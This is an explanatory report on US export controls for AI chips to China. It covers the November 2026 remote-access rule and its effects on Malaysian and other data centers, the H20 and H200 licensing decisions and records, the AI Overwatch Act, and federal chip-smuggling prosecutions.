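Much of the renting happened in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of its data center capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. That figure includes capacity for ordinary cloud services and storage, so it doesn't measure their share of Johor's AI chips.

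Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, gave a different impression. He said the big cloud companies in Malaysia are "generally western-dominated" and mostly use their capacity themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. He and S&P Global could both be right, because he was talking about the whole country, and perhaps about companies that run their own data centers, whereas S&P Global counted leases in one state. The Malaysian government can't settle the question because its trade ministry has no details of operators' Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

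Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion across 86 projects, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The country has approved 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts.

### The license for data centers with Chinese customers

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* in mid-November 2026, while US authorities were investigating alleged diversion by Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale interprets this wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The rule uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "AI", but it covers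 the same chips and servers (3A090 and 4A090, except the high-bandwidth memory in 3A090.c).

The main provision applies to data centers anywhere in the world. A seller needs a license to send chips to one if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, companies covered by the headquarters rule access to more than 12 million TPP. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

That is about 95 servers. With GB300s the limit is 300 chips or fewer. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, so a Chinese company can rent a cluster a little over a third that size without anyone needing a license under this provision.

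BIS counts capacity across "linked data centers", which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. An operator can't, therefore, split 1,500 chips between two connected buildings to stay under the threshold. But BIS set no limit on how much a Chinese company may rent in total, so one company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without putting any of them over the threshold. This wouldn't help much with training one very large model, but it would work well for running finished models, unless BIS decides that the tenant's own software links the sites by spreading requests among them.

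It is less clear whether BIS would count the access of several Chinese tenants in one building together or separately. WilmerHale describes the access that "companies" within the rule's scope receive, while National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes access for "a company". A cautious operator would add the tenants' access together.

Access also counts if a company outside China uses the chips on a Chinese company's behalf. According to Holland & Knight, BIS applies this to customers that train models for a covered company, take part in training them or provide models to one. The last category is so broad that it might include a Thai developer that rents 1,000 H100s and has one corporate customer in Shanghai.

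The license requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data center starts serving a Chinese tenant above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, which needs a license even though the chips have not moved. Whoever has the chips must get the license, including an operator that had no part in importing them.

BIS will judge these applications case by case, but Legal 500 notes that the agency hasn't explained what factors will decide a case. BIS reviews direct sales to Chinese companies the same way for some lower-performance chips, which since January 2026 have included Nvidia's H200 and so presumably the weaker H100. For the most powerful chips, such as the GB300, BIS presumes denial of a direct sale, so it is officially more open to renting those chips than to selling them.

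No license is necessary if the tenant uses the chips only for a "commercial recommender system", meaning one designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. Product suggestions in an online shop and the ranking of a social media feed both qualify. The supplier must report the customer, the TPP and the checks it made to BIS. Systems that generate text, images, video or software, or that contain a model capable of doing so, don't qualify, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Many companies may want to build recommender systems on language models, so the exception could cover fewer systems in practice.

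The "exclusively" condition is also hard to check, because the same H100s can rank videos at one time and train a chatbot at another. Katten also found an apparent contradiction. The binding text exempts recommender systems, but the preamble requires their operators to have a license after 90 days.

**Customer checks.** A seller must get information on how the foreign data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in an arms-embargoed country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Sellers who ship without a license must also tell the recipient that a later change of use may require a license.

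**The 90-day deadline.** Data centers that already gave covered companies a "significant" amount of computing power must obtain a license by 17 February 2027 or face "future export restrictions". BIS didn't define "significant", but A&O Shearman thinks 12 million TPP is a reasonable guess. A pending application isn't enough, and BIS hasn't explained what happens if it doesn't decide by the deadline.

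### Licenses for five more countries

The rule also requires a license to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries, regardless of their intended use. BIS wrote that the five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It will review each application individually, considering how good the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. The Commerce Department can add other countries, and it may consider import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

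Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States don't need the license. Their suppliers must send BIS a monthly report on these sales, listing the companies involved and their parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the destination. Server factories can keep operating because the exception for companies that make and store chips remained in force after the AI Diffusion Rule was withdrawn.

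Malaysia and Singapore are now worse off than the Emirates, where BIS presumes approval. The published reasons don't fully explain the choice of countries. According to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026), the US government listed Brazil because its data center industry is growing fast and because Huawei runs cloud services there. Neither reason is evidence that anyone has diverted chips through Brazil, and Washington doesn't accuse the country of doing so deliberately.

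### A wider reading of the headquarters rule

The headquarters rule requires a license to export AI chips "for" a covered company. Many sellers took this to mean chips that such a company would own or receive. In the November 2026 preamble, BIS wrote that the rule had never been limited to those chips. It also covers sales in which the Chinese company is the direct or indirect purchaser, or is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data center, with more than half of its computing power.

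On that reading, some rentals that companies had treated as lawful had involved violations for up to three years. BIS advised companies in that position to disclose the violations voluntarily. This is awkward for sellers that relied on BIS's earlier statement that renting out computing capacity wasn't covered, and Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before disclosing.

### A Malaysian data center with a Chinese tenant

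Suppose a Malaysian company has a data center in Johor with 2,000 H100s (250 servers), all imported before the rule. A Shenzhen company's Singapore subsidiary rents some of the chips to train a chatbot. The headquarters rule covers the subsidiary because its parent is Chinese.

| H100s rented | TPP | Share of the data center | License for the renting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 9.5 million | 30% | None |
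| 900 | 14.2 million | 45% | Needed, decided case by case |
| 1,100 | 17.4 million | 55% | Needed, and the headquarters rule also comes into play |

If the tenant has 600 chips and asks for 900 in January 2027, the operator needs a license before it agrees. If the tenant already had 900 on 19 November, the operator has until 17 February to get one.

At 1,100 chips, the tenant uses more than half the data center, so BIS would regard it as the primary user. The headquarters rule would then also apply. BIS would probably review H100s case by case under that rule too, but it would presume denial if the data center held GB300s. The supplier might also have a problem if it knew, when it sold the servers, that the Chinese company would be the main user.

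If the operator orders another 1,000 H100s for Malaysia, the order needs a license even after the Chinese tenant has left. The supplier will also ask about the operator's customers, and if confidentiality agreements prevent the operator from answering, the supplier has to assume the answers would be unfavorable.

An American cloud company could buy the same 1,000 chips for a data center next door without that license, as long as the supplier filed its monthly reports. It would still need a license to rent 900 H100s to the tenant from Shenzhen, because the remote-access control has no exception for American operators. Moving the business to Frankfurt would remove the need for a license for the destination, but not for the tenant.

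### How the rule compares with the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally removed the country tiers, national allocations, exceptions for close partners and small orders, trusted status for data centers, and control on model weights. It kept the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

| | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | November 2026 rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
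| License by destination | Every country, with exceptions | October 2023 list plus five countries |
| Cap on quantity | About 50,000 H100s per country over three years, more with trusted status | None |
| Small order by a Malaysian company | No license up to about 1,700 H100s a year | License |
| American cloud company in Malaysia | With universal status, at most 7% of its computing power | No cap, monthly reports |
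| Chinese companies renting abroad | Conditions aimed at training the largest models | License above about 750 H100s |
| Model weights | License for the largest closed models | None |

The new rule is much lighter for the Polish company that wanted 20,000 H100s in Warsaw. The company can buy them all at once without a license if its Chinese customers stay under the threshold, and it doesn't have to rebuild its data center to American security standards. A Malaysian university that wants one server is worse off, because it could have had the server without a license under the AI Diffusion Rule.

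WilmerHale calls the new threshold notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule allowed small orders of more than twice that size without a license, and expects more companies to reach it. But the two limits aren't directly comparable, because the older one counted everything a buyer ordered in a year, whereas the new one counts only what Chinese and other covered companies use. A data center with 50,000 chips and no such customers would not reach it.

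The new rule also shifts much of the work from officials to companies. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS would have tracked allocations and vetted data centers. Now every supplier has to find out who is behind its customers' customers, in countries where it previously only had to know who was buying. The new rule also drops the AI Diffusion Rule's other aim of keeping the largest clusters in the United States and close partner countries, so an American company can build a cluster of any size in Johor.

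### Does BIS have power over computing services?

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of this. The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology, and a company that rents out remote access to a chip transfers none of these. BIS had also argued for a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let it restrict foreign adversaries' access to technology through cloud services. Congress described the bill as an expansion of BIS's authority. The bill has some bipartisan support but has not become law.

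BIS may still have had the power, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they think they already have. BIS can also point to the rule's wording. The rule mostly requires licenses for shipping chips to certain data centers, which is an ordinary export control on an end use. For chips already installed, it relies on the definition of an in-country transfer, which has long included a change of end use.

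The answer is weakest for existing tenants. If a data center in Johor has rented 900 H100s to the same Chinese company since 2024, neither the chips nor their use has changed, so it is hard to see what has been transferred. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day license would lift.

BIS may not need to win that argument. Nearly every data center operator will want more American chips, and BIS can require a license for an operator's next order by writing to the supplier. The threat of "future export restrictions" therefore works even if the license for existing services has no clear legal basis. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts BIS from most of the usual court review of agency decisions, which would make a challenge difficult.

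### Reactions

Amir said on 25 November that Malaysia would comply, while the trade ministry held talks with Washington. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, planned to notify all 117 approved projects once the United States had officially communicated its requirements. He also wants a law requiring data centers to disclose how many US-controlled GPUs they import.

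Malaysia may find it hard to learn who uses the chips. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said that operators had never had to disclose their customers and that most had signed confidentiality agreements. He added that some companies provide only the building and the power, and may know little about who uses the computers inside.

The bank CIMB expects Malaysia to lose the most in Southeast Asia. In its worst case, with six months of disruption and 25 percent of ongoing construction postponed, growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower. The economy grew 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, so even this would be a small loss nationally, though it would affect Johor more. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, said investors in Johor had become "more selective" but hadn't left.

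Singapore's government said it was studying the rule and asking US authorities how its companies could keep "trusted access" to chips, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls but doesn't want companies to use Singapore to get around those controls. The Straits Times described the likely result as a two-tier market, in which local operators apply for licenses while Amazon, Microsoft and Google don't.

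Brazil's software industry association, ABES, made the same complaint about unequal competition and warned that universities and research centers could also suffer. The government set up a task force under two ministers and stressed that the rule requires authorisation but doesn't ban sales. Companies and governments can ask BIS for changes until 19 January 2027.

Nvidia said it would apply the remote-access rules worldwide and work with the rest of the industry on complying with them.

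A large data center complex at Pecém, in the northeastern Brazilian state of Ceará, may show how much the headquarters rule now covers. The complex is linked to ByteDance, and its first phase is still under construction. Exame notes that Brazil's place on the list doesn't block any particular project. But if the complex uses American AI chips and ByteDance takes more than half of the computing power, the chips would need a license under BIS's reading of the headquarters rule, even if Brazil came off the list.

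## Which AI chips has the US let China buy?

The US government changed its policy several times on which AI chips companies could sell to China. Until April 2025, Nvidia could ship the H20 there without a license. The government then stopped those sales, allowed them again that summer, and in December 2025 agreed to allow the H200, which is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20. China discouraged its companies from buying either chip, and in November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

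### The H20 and the 15 percent share

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the October 2023 thresholds. In April 2025 the US government told the company it now needed a license to sell the chip in China. Nvidia had large stocks of the H20, which few customers elsewhere wanted, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for them and for supplies it had already ordered.

In July, Nvidia said US officials had assured it that the licenses would come promptly, according to the hardware news site Wccftech. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, objected that the H20 had "played a significant role" in the rise of companies like DeepSeek. In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China and called the chip "obsolete", according to the NZ Herald's *'Spending could tighten': Nvidia shares dip on AI market concerns*.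 Both men had a point, since the H20 is weak at training large models but good at running them.

The revenue share was legally questionable. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for license applications. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress examine whether the government could legally take the money. Some former officials also objected to trading national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions, because the United States had previously refused to negotiate with China on those terms.

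There was little revenue to share. Beijing raised security concerns about Nvidia's chips and urged Chinese companies to buy local ones. Although Washington had agreed to the sales, Nvidia left the H20 out of the next-quarter forecast it gave at the end of August.

### What the H200 added

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 and AMD the MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent cut for the US government, according to JD Supra (2026). The table compares the H200 with the H20 and the B200. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H200's, and the government still doesn't let China buy it. The speeds and memory sizes come from Nvidia.

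| | H20 | H200 | B200 (Blackwell) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,824 | 36,000 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 141 | 180 |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| Links to other chips (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |

The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. It has 6.7 times the computing power of the H20 but only 20 percent more memory speed, so the December decision mattered much more for training models than for running them. An H200 can read an 80-gigabyte model from memory 60 times a second, compared with 50 times for an H20 and 100 for a B200.

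Nvidia also asked to sell Blackwell chips to China, and the administration did not approve it, according to Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*. (Hopper is the generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20.)

### The conditions in the January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into its regulations on 15 January 2026. For buyers in China and Macau, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just under both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both.

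The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. A new chip designed to fit the limits, as Nvidia's A800 and H20 were, therefore wouldn't qualify. The H20 was made for China and probably wouldn't meet the condition, so BIS presumably still handles it under the separate requirement of April 2025.

The applicant must certify several things:

- **Supply.** The exports will not delay any order from a US customer. Making the chips will not use factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for US users.
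- **Quantity.** The total computing power of the product sent to China and Macau will be at most half of what the company has shipped to US users since the product went on sale.
- **Users.** No military, intelligence or weapons user will get the chips or have remote access to them, and neither will anyone on the Entity List. The buyer must explain how it screens its own customers. It must also name any remote users from a list of eight countries that includes China, Russia and Iran.
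- **Rented chips.** If the buyer rents out the chips, no one may pass on the weights of models trained on them to a user the license doesn't cover, unless BIS agrees.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory in the United States will check each shipment, usually by sampling, to confirm that the chips perform as described.

The promise about factory capacity is the hardest to keep because TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips on closely related processes. A new batch of H200s for China therefore probably takes up capacity that could have made Blackwells for American buyers. Nvidia could more easily certify H200s already in stock.

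The quantity limit lets Nvidia send China up to half as many H200s as it has shipped to US users. The limit rises only as Americans buy more H200s, and they have largely moved on to newer chips. The laboratory test confirms what a chip is before it leaves the country, but it can't show where the chip goes afterwards.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad. Under the January rule, if Alibaba applied for H200s for a data center in Hangzhou, BIS would judge the application on its merits, but it would presume denial for the same chips in Frankfurt.

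The new policy also covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS would still presume denial for chips sent straight from there to China. The chips must therefore enter the United States first, where the laboratory tests them and the government collects its 25 percent. Trump set the charge in a proclamation on 14 January as an import tariff on advanced chips not meant for the US technology supply chain, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Taxing the chips as imports seems to avoid the constitutional ban on taxing exports, which may be why the government chose this route.

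### The licensing records

License applications are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish the records for AI chips. Between December 2025 and 11 May 2026, companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them.

That is about a quarter of what companies asked for. BIS did not necessarily refuse the rest, since some applications may still have been under review on 11 May. The approved chips were H200s and MI325Xs. At least 225,000 were MI325Xs, the more powerful of the two, so the total is equivalent to at least 950,000 H100s. That is about 19 times the computing power that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to a country such as Poland for three years.

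These are the main buyers named in Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) and Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026).

| Buyer | Chips approved |
| --- | --- |
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | about 150,000 |
| Didi, a ride-hailing company | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD, a carmaker | 4,000 |

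Tencent's and ByteDance's chips were split about evenly between Nvidia and AMD. BIS probably capped each buyer at 75,000 chips from any one manufacturer, since that figure recurs so often.

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30 percent of the chips went to such companies, and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious national security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). His figure is right for approved chips, of which the four companies account for 272,000, or 31 percent. But the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD only in June, after the period the records cover, according to RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026). Tencent, which had been on the list since January 2025,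 accounts for 17 percent of the approved chips. The Pentagon's list is separate from the Entity List and doesn't prevent BIS from granting a license.

The lesser-known companies in the records may be more worrying. In April 2026 Nvidia applied to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service, a company with ties to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation for alleged smuggling. Nvidia says it never shipped Lettall an H200 and never will. Other applications listed Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix as possible installers of the servers. Dhar recounts in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that New York Times reporters had visited the two companies' offices in China and found them empty. Mast called them "fake companies".

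An empty office resembles the warning signs that BIS had published a year earlier, but Nvidia and AMD described the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. The Commerce Department replied that several agencies take part in each licensing decision. Nvidia said that all its shipments were legal and authorised.

### Approved is not delivered

On 11 May 2026 none of the approved chips had left for China. The later evidence comes from BIS and Nvidia:

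- In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but were very few.
- For the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper data center chips to China, about 2 percent of its revenue.
- On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was "no longer shipping" these chips to China. She gave no reason.

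Nvidia hasn't said how much of the $2.4 billion came from H200s, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). If all of it did, the money would have bought roughly 100,000 chips at Anthropic's estimate of an H100's price (about $23,500). H200s cost more than that, so the real number was probably lower.

Financial Express also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong until they got permission to enter mainland China. At the same price they would be worth $14 billion, about six times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. Kessler's testimony makes it unlikely that Nvidia sold many of them before August. Either Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of them as sales, or the estimate is too high. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so if the chips are there, they have already been exported.

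China's government approved few purchases because it distrusted the arrangement and wanted to promote Chinese chips, according to Dhar. Several large internet companies still got about 10,000 H200s each, enough to train a model like DeepSeek's V3 several times. Nvidia's halt doesn't bind AMD, which said only that it complies with US law.

### Would sales keep China on American chips?

According to Reuters' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales*, Trump argued that selling the H200 would reduce demand for Chinese chips and so keep US companies ahead. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months on similar grounds. A company that writes its software for Nvidia's chips has to rewrite much of it to switch to Huawei's, so each sale makes the next one more likely. Kessler said the policy would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

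*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), by a former congressman, compares restricting chip exports to Congress's 1998 decision to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts, and the US industry lost customers. The comparison holds only if China can make enough good chips to replace American ones, as foreign satellite makers could.

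The argument for selling chips to China depends first on China buying them. Beijing decides how many American chips its companies can import, and it has kept the number low. By the day BIS released the rule, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had already said that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

It also depends on each H200 replacing a Chinese chip. As long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, an imported H200 takes no sale away from it and adds to China's total. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall. Very few H200s arrived in those months, so we can't tell from these figures whether imports would have slowed Huawei's growth. The requests for 3.4 million chips suggest a shortage, though buyers who expect rationing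 often ask for more than they need.

The software part of the argument is stronger. Even in a shortage, engineers who train their models on H200s keep using Nvidia's tools, which could matter once Chinese chips are plentiful. But Beijing is trying to keep engineers from relying on those tools, and a few tens of thousands of chips won't do much to stop that effort.

Supporters of sales also say that the revenue pays for American research. Nvidia's sales in general do, but China now contributes little. Even if all 879,868 approved chips had shipped at $23,500 each, Nvidia and AMD together would have received about $21 billion, while Nvidia alone took in $115.8 billion in a single quarter.

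### Is computing power what China lacks?

Opponents of the sales argue that China has the engineers, money and data, and is mainly short of chips. In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, called China's lack of advanced chips "the central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States in AI. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reported that all the witnesses at that hearing doubted that China was about to take the lead, but warned that more American chips would help its AI industry and its military.

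Moolenaar (2025) wrote to Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, that the H200 decision could give China "potentially millions of chips that are generations beyond its domestic capabilities". His worry about numbers was reasonable, since companies later asked for 3.4 million. The claim about generations is less convincing. Huawei's 910C does about 752 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to the paper on Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system. That gives the chip a TPP of about 12,000, three quarters of the H200's, though it has less memory and some of its dies came from TSMC. China's bigger problem is making enough chips like it.

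The administration replied that the chips it was allowing were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). Each chip is less powerful, but a buyer can use more of them. About 2.3 H200s match the computing power of one B200. Together they draw around 60 percent more electricity than one B200 and need more links between chips, which raises the cost of a training run without preventing it. If all the approved chips arrived, they would match the computing power of about 418,000 B200s.

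BIS also relies on buyers to keep the chips from the military. In 2022 it said that military-civil fusion makes military use hard to rule out, and a buyer's promise to screen its customers doesn't remove that difficulty. The January rule makes more sense if the chips have little military value or if its terms keep quantities low, but 879,868 approvals in five months is a large quantity.

China's import limits did more than the US license conditions to keep the chips out. Both sides' predictions are therefore mostly untested, and Beijing could change the result by approving more imports while American companies have licenses to sell.

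### The AI Overwatch Act

Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, less than two weeks after Trump's H200 announcement. As with arms sales, the administration would have to notify Congress before allowing sales of AI chips to China and other adversaries, and Congress could block them. The draft covered every chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025).

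Sacks opposed the bill. ArcaMax reported that he publicly agreed with a post that said the bill would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee still approved it 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026, after adding a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

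*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill gained momentum from a scandal in November. According to the roundup, Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its members. Leaders of both parties in the House then supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill, the roundup reports.

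On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act in the final defense bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that this was the last approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law. Both chambers still have to vote on the package, and the White House often asks for changes at this stage. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed.

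Reports differ on how long the bill's ban would last. Eastland writes that the bill would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the revised version as a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. The bill would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips in data centers abroad.

Trump has repeatedly said that he doesn't want China to have Blackwell chips, so the ban would mostly write his current policy into law and stop him from relaxing it in a trade deal. It appears to cover only chips more powerful than the H200, so BIS could keep licensing that chip.

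## Who has been prosecuted for smuggling AI chips?

Between August 2025 and October 2026, the US Justice Department announced six main cases against a total of 16 people accused of sending AI chips to China without a license. At least two have pleaded guilty, and a third probably has. The others are presumed innocent. The only known prison sentence is a year and a day.

### Offences and maximum sentences

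The main offence is sending controlled chips to China without a license, which violates the Export Control Reform Act. US rules treat a shipment that only passes through Malaysia as an export to China, so an exporter who intends to send chips to Shenzhen through Kuala Lumpur needs a license for China before the chips leave California. Prosecutors usually add charges under more general laws.

| Offence | Maximum prison term per count |
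| --- | --- |
| Breaking the Export Control Reform Act, or conspiring to | 20 years |
| Money laundering, or conspiring to | 20 years |
| Smuggling goods out of the United States | 10 years |
| Conspiring to smuggle | 5 or 10 years, depending on the case |
| Conspiring to defraud the United States | 5 years |

BIS can fine a company that broke the rules by mistake, but for a criminal conviction under the Act, prosecutors have to prove that the person acted willfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. False labels and private messages matter so much in these cases because they can help show that knowledge. Someone who thought the sale was legal would have had little reason to write "computer parts" on a box of H100s. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), notes that prosecutors present willful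 violations as national security crimes, not technical lapses.

The maximum sentences are a poor guide to the sentence a defendant will get. Hon Ning Ho, in the Janford Realtor case, faces 18 counts whose maximums add up to 330 years. CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers* reported that the maximums for Greg Lui's three counts add up to 50 years, while other outlets gave 20 years, the limit for a single count.

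### ALX Solutions

Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, ran ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, near Los Angeles, that opened shortly after BIS began requiring licenses for AI chips. Agents arrested both in August 2025. In *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, the Justice Department accuses them of exporting chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China between October 2022 and July 2025.

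Investigators built much of the case from export and business records. They found at least 21 ALX shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, which arrange transport and have no use for AI chips. None of the supposed recipients had paid ALX. Its money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. Agents then searched the office and seized the defendants' phones, which held messages about sending controlled chips through Malaysia to avoid US law.

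According to court papers cited in Coinlive's *US Cracks Down On Illegal AI Chip Exports*, a 2023 invoice to the server maker Supermicro covered an order of more than $28.4 million for a customer in Singapore, and a US official found no such company at the customer's address.

*Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (Clough, 2026) reports that a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty on 16 January 2026 to conspiring to export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars". On 12 June a judge in the same federal district sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for the same kind of conspiracy (Clough, 2026). The sentence probably belongs to the Geng and Yang case, because the court, the nationality and the value all fit Geng or Yang, but this is only an inference.

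Federal prisoners can earn time off for good behaviour only if their sentence is longer than a year, so the extra day can get someone out after about ten months.

### Janford Realtor

Prosecutors say that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used their company in Tampa, Florida, Janford Realtor, as a front for buying Nvidia chips. The company never handled a property deal. Brian Raymond, who ran an electronics company in Alabama, allegedly supplied chips to Ho and others. The fourth defendant is Jing Chen, who was in the United States on a student visa. Agents arrested all four in November 2025.

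The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes four exports. The first two allegedly sent 400 Nvidia A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. Fortune (2025) reported that the chips travelled from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand.

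The quantities are small by the standards of AI companies. An A100 does about a third as much arithmetic as an H100, so the 400 chips that allegedly arrived have the computing power of about 126 H100s, or 16 servers. The defendants received $3.89 million from China, which is less than $10,000 per A100 if all of it paid for those chips.

The government also wants to confiscate the 50 H200s. The last reported step in the case is the arrests.

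### Hao Global and Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu, a naturalised US citizen who lives near Houston, was the first person to admit smuggling AI chips. He and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025, and the court unsealed the records on 8 December. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in charge, called it the first conviction in a case about diverting AI chips, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

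Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014, but the company was inactive until October 2024, when he began ordering H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* describes his first deal, worth $10.8 million, using court papers. Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the chips couldn't leave the country without a license. On 12 November 2024 he travelled to North Carolina to inspect them, then sent shipping papers that described them as "Computer Servers". The chips went to Singapore on 25 November, and from there to Hong Kong.

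In February 2025 Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta. The offences continued until May, when agents arrested Hsu.

Four different sums of around $50 million appear in this case, and they are easy to confuse:

- $53 million is what Hsu paid the supplier.
- More than $50 million is what he and his company received by wire from China.
- About $50 million is the value of the chips that prosecutors think reached China.
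- More than $50 million is the value of the Nvidia products and cash that agents seized in the whole investigation, called Operation Gatekeeper.

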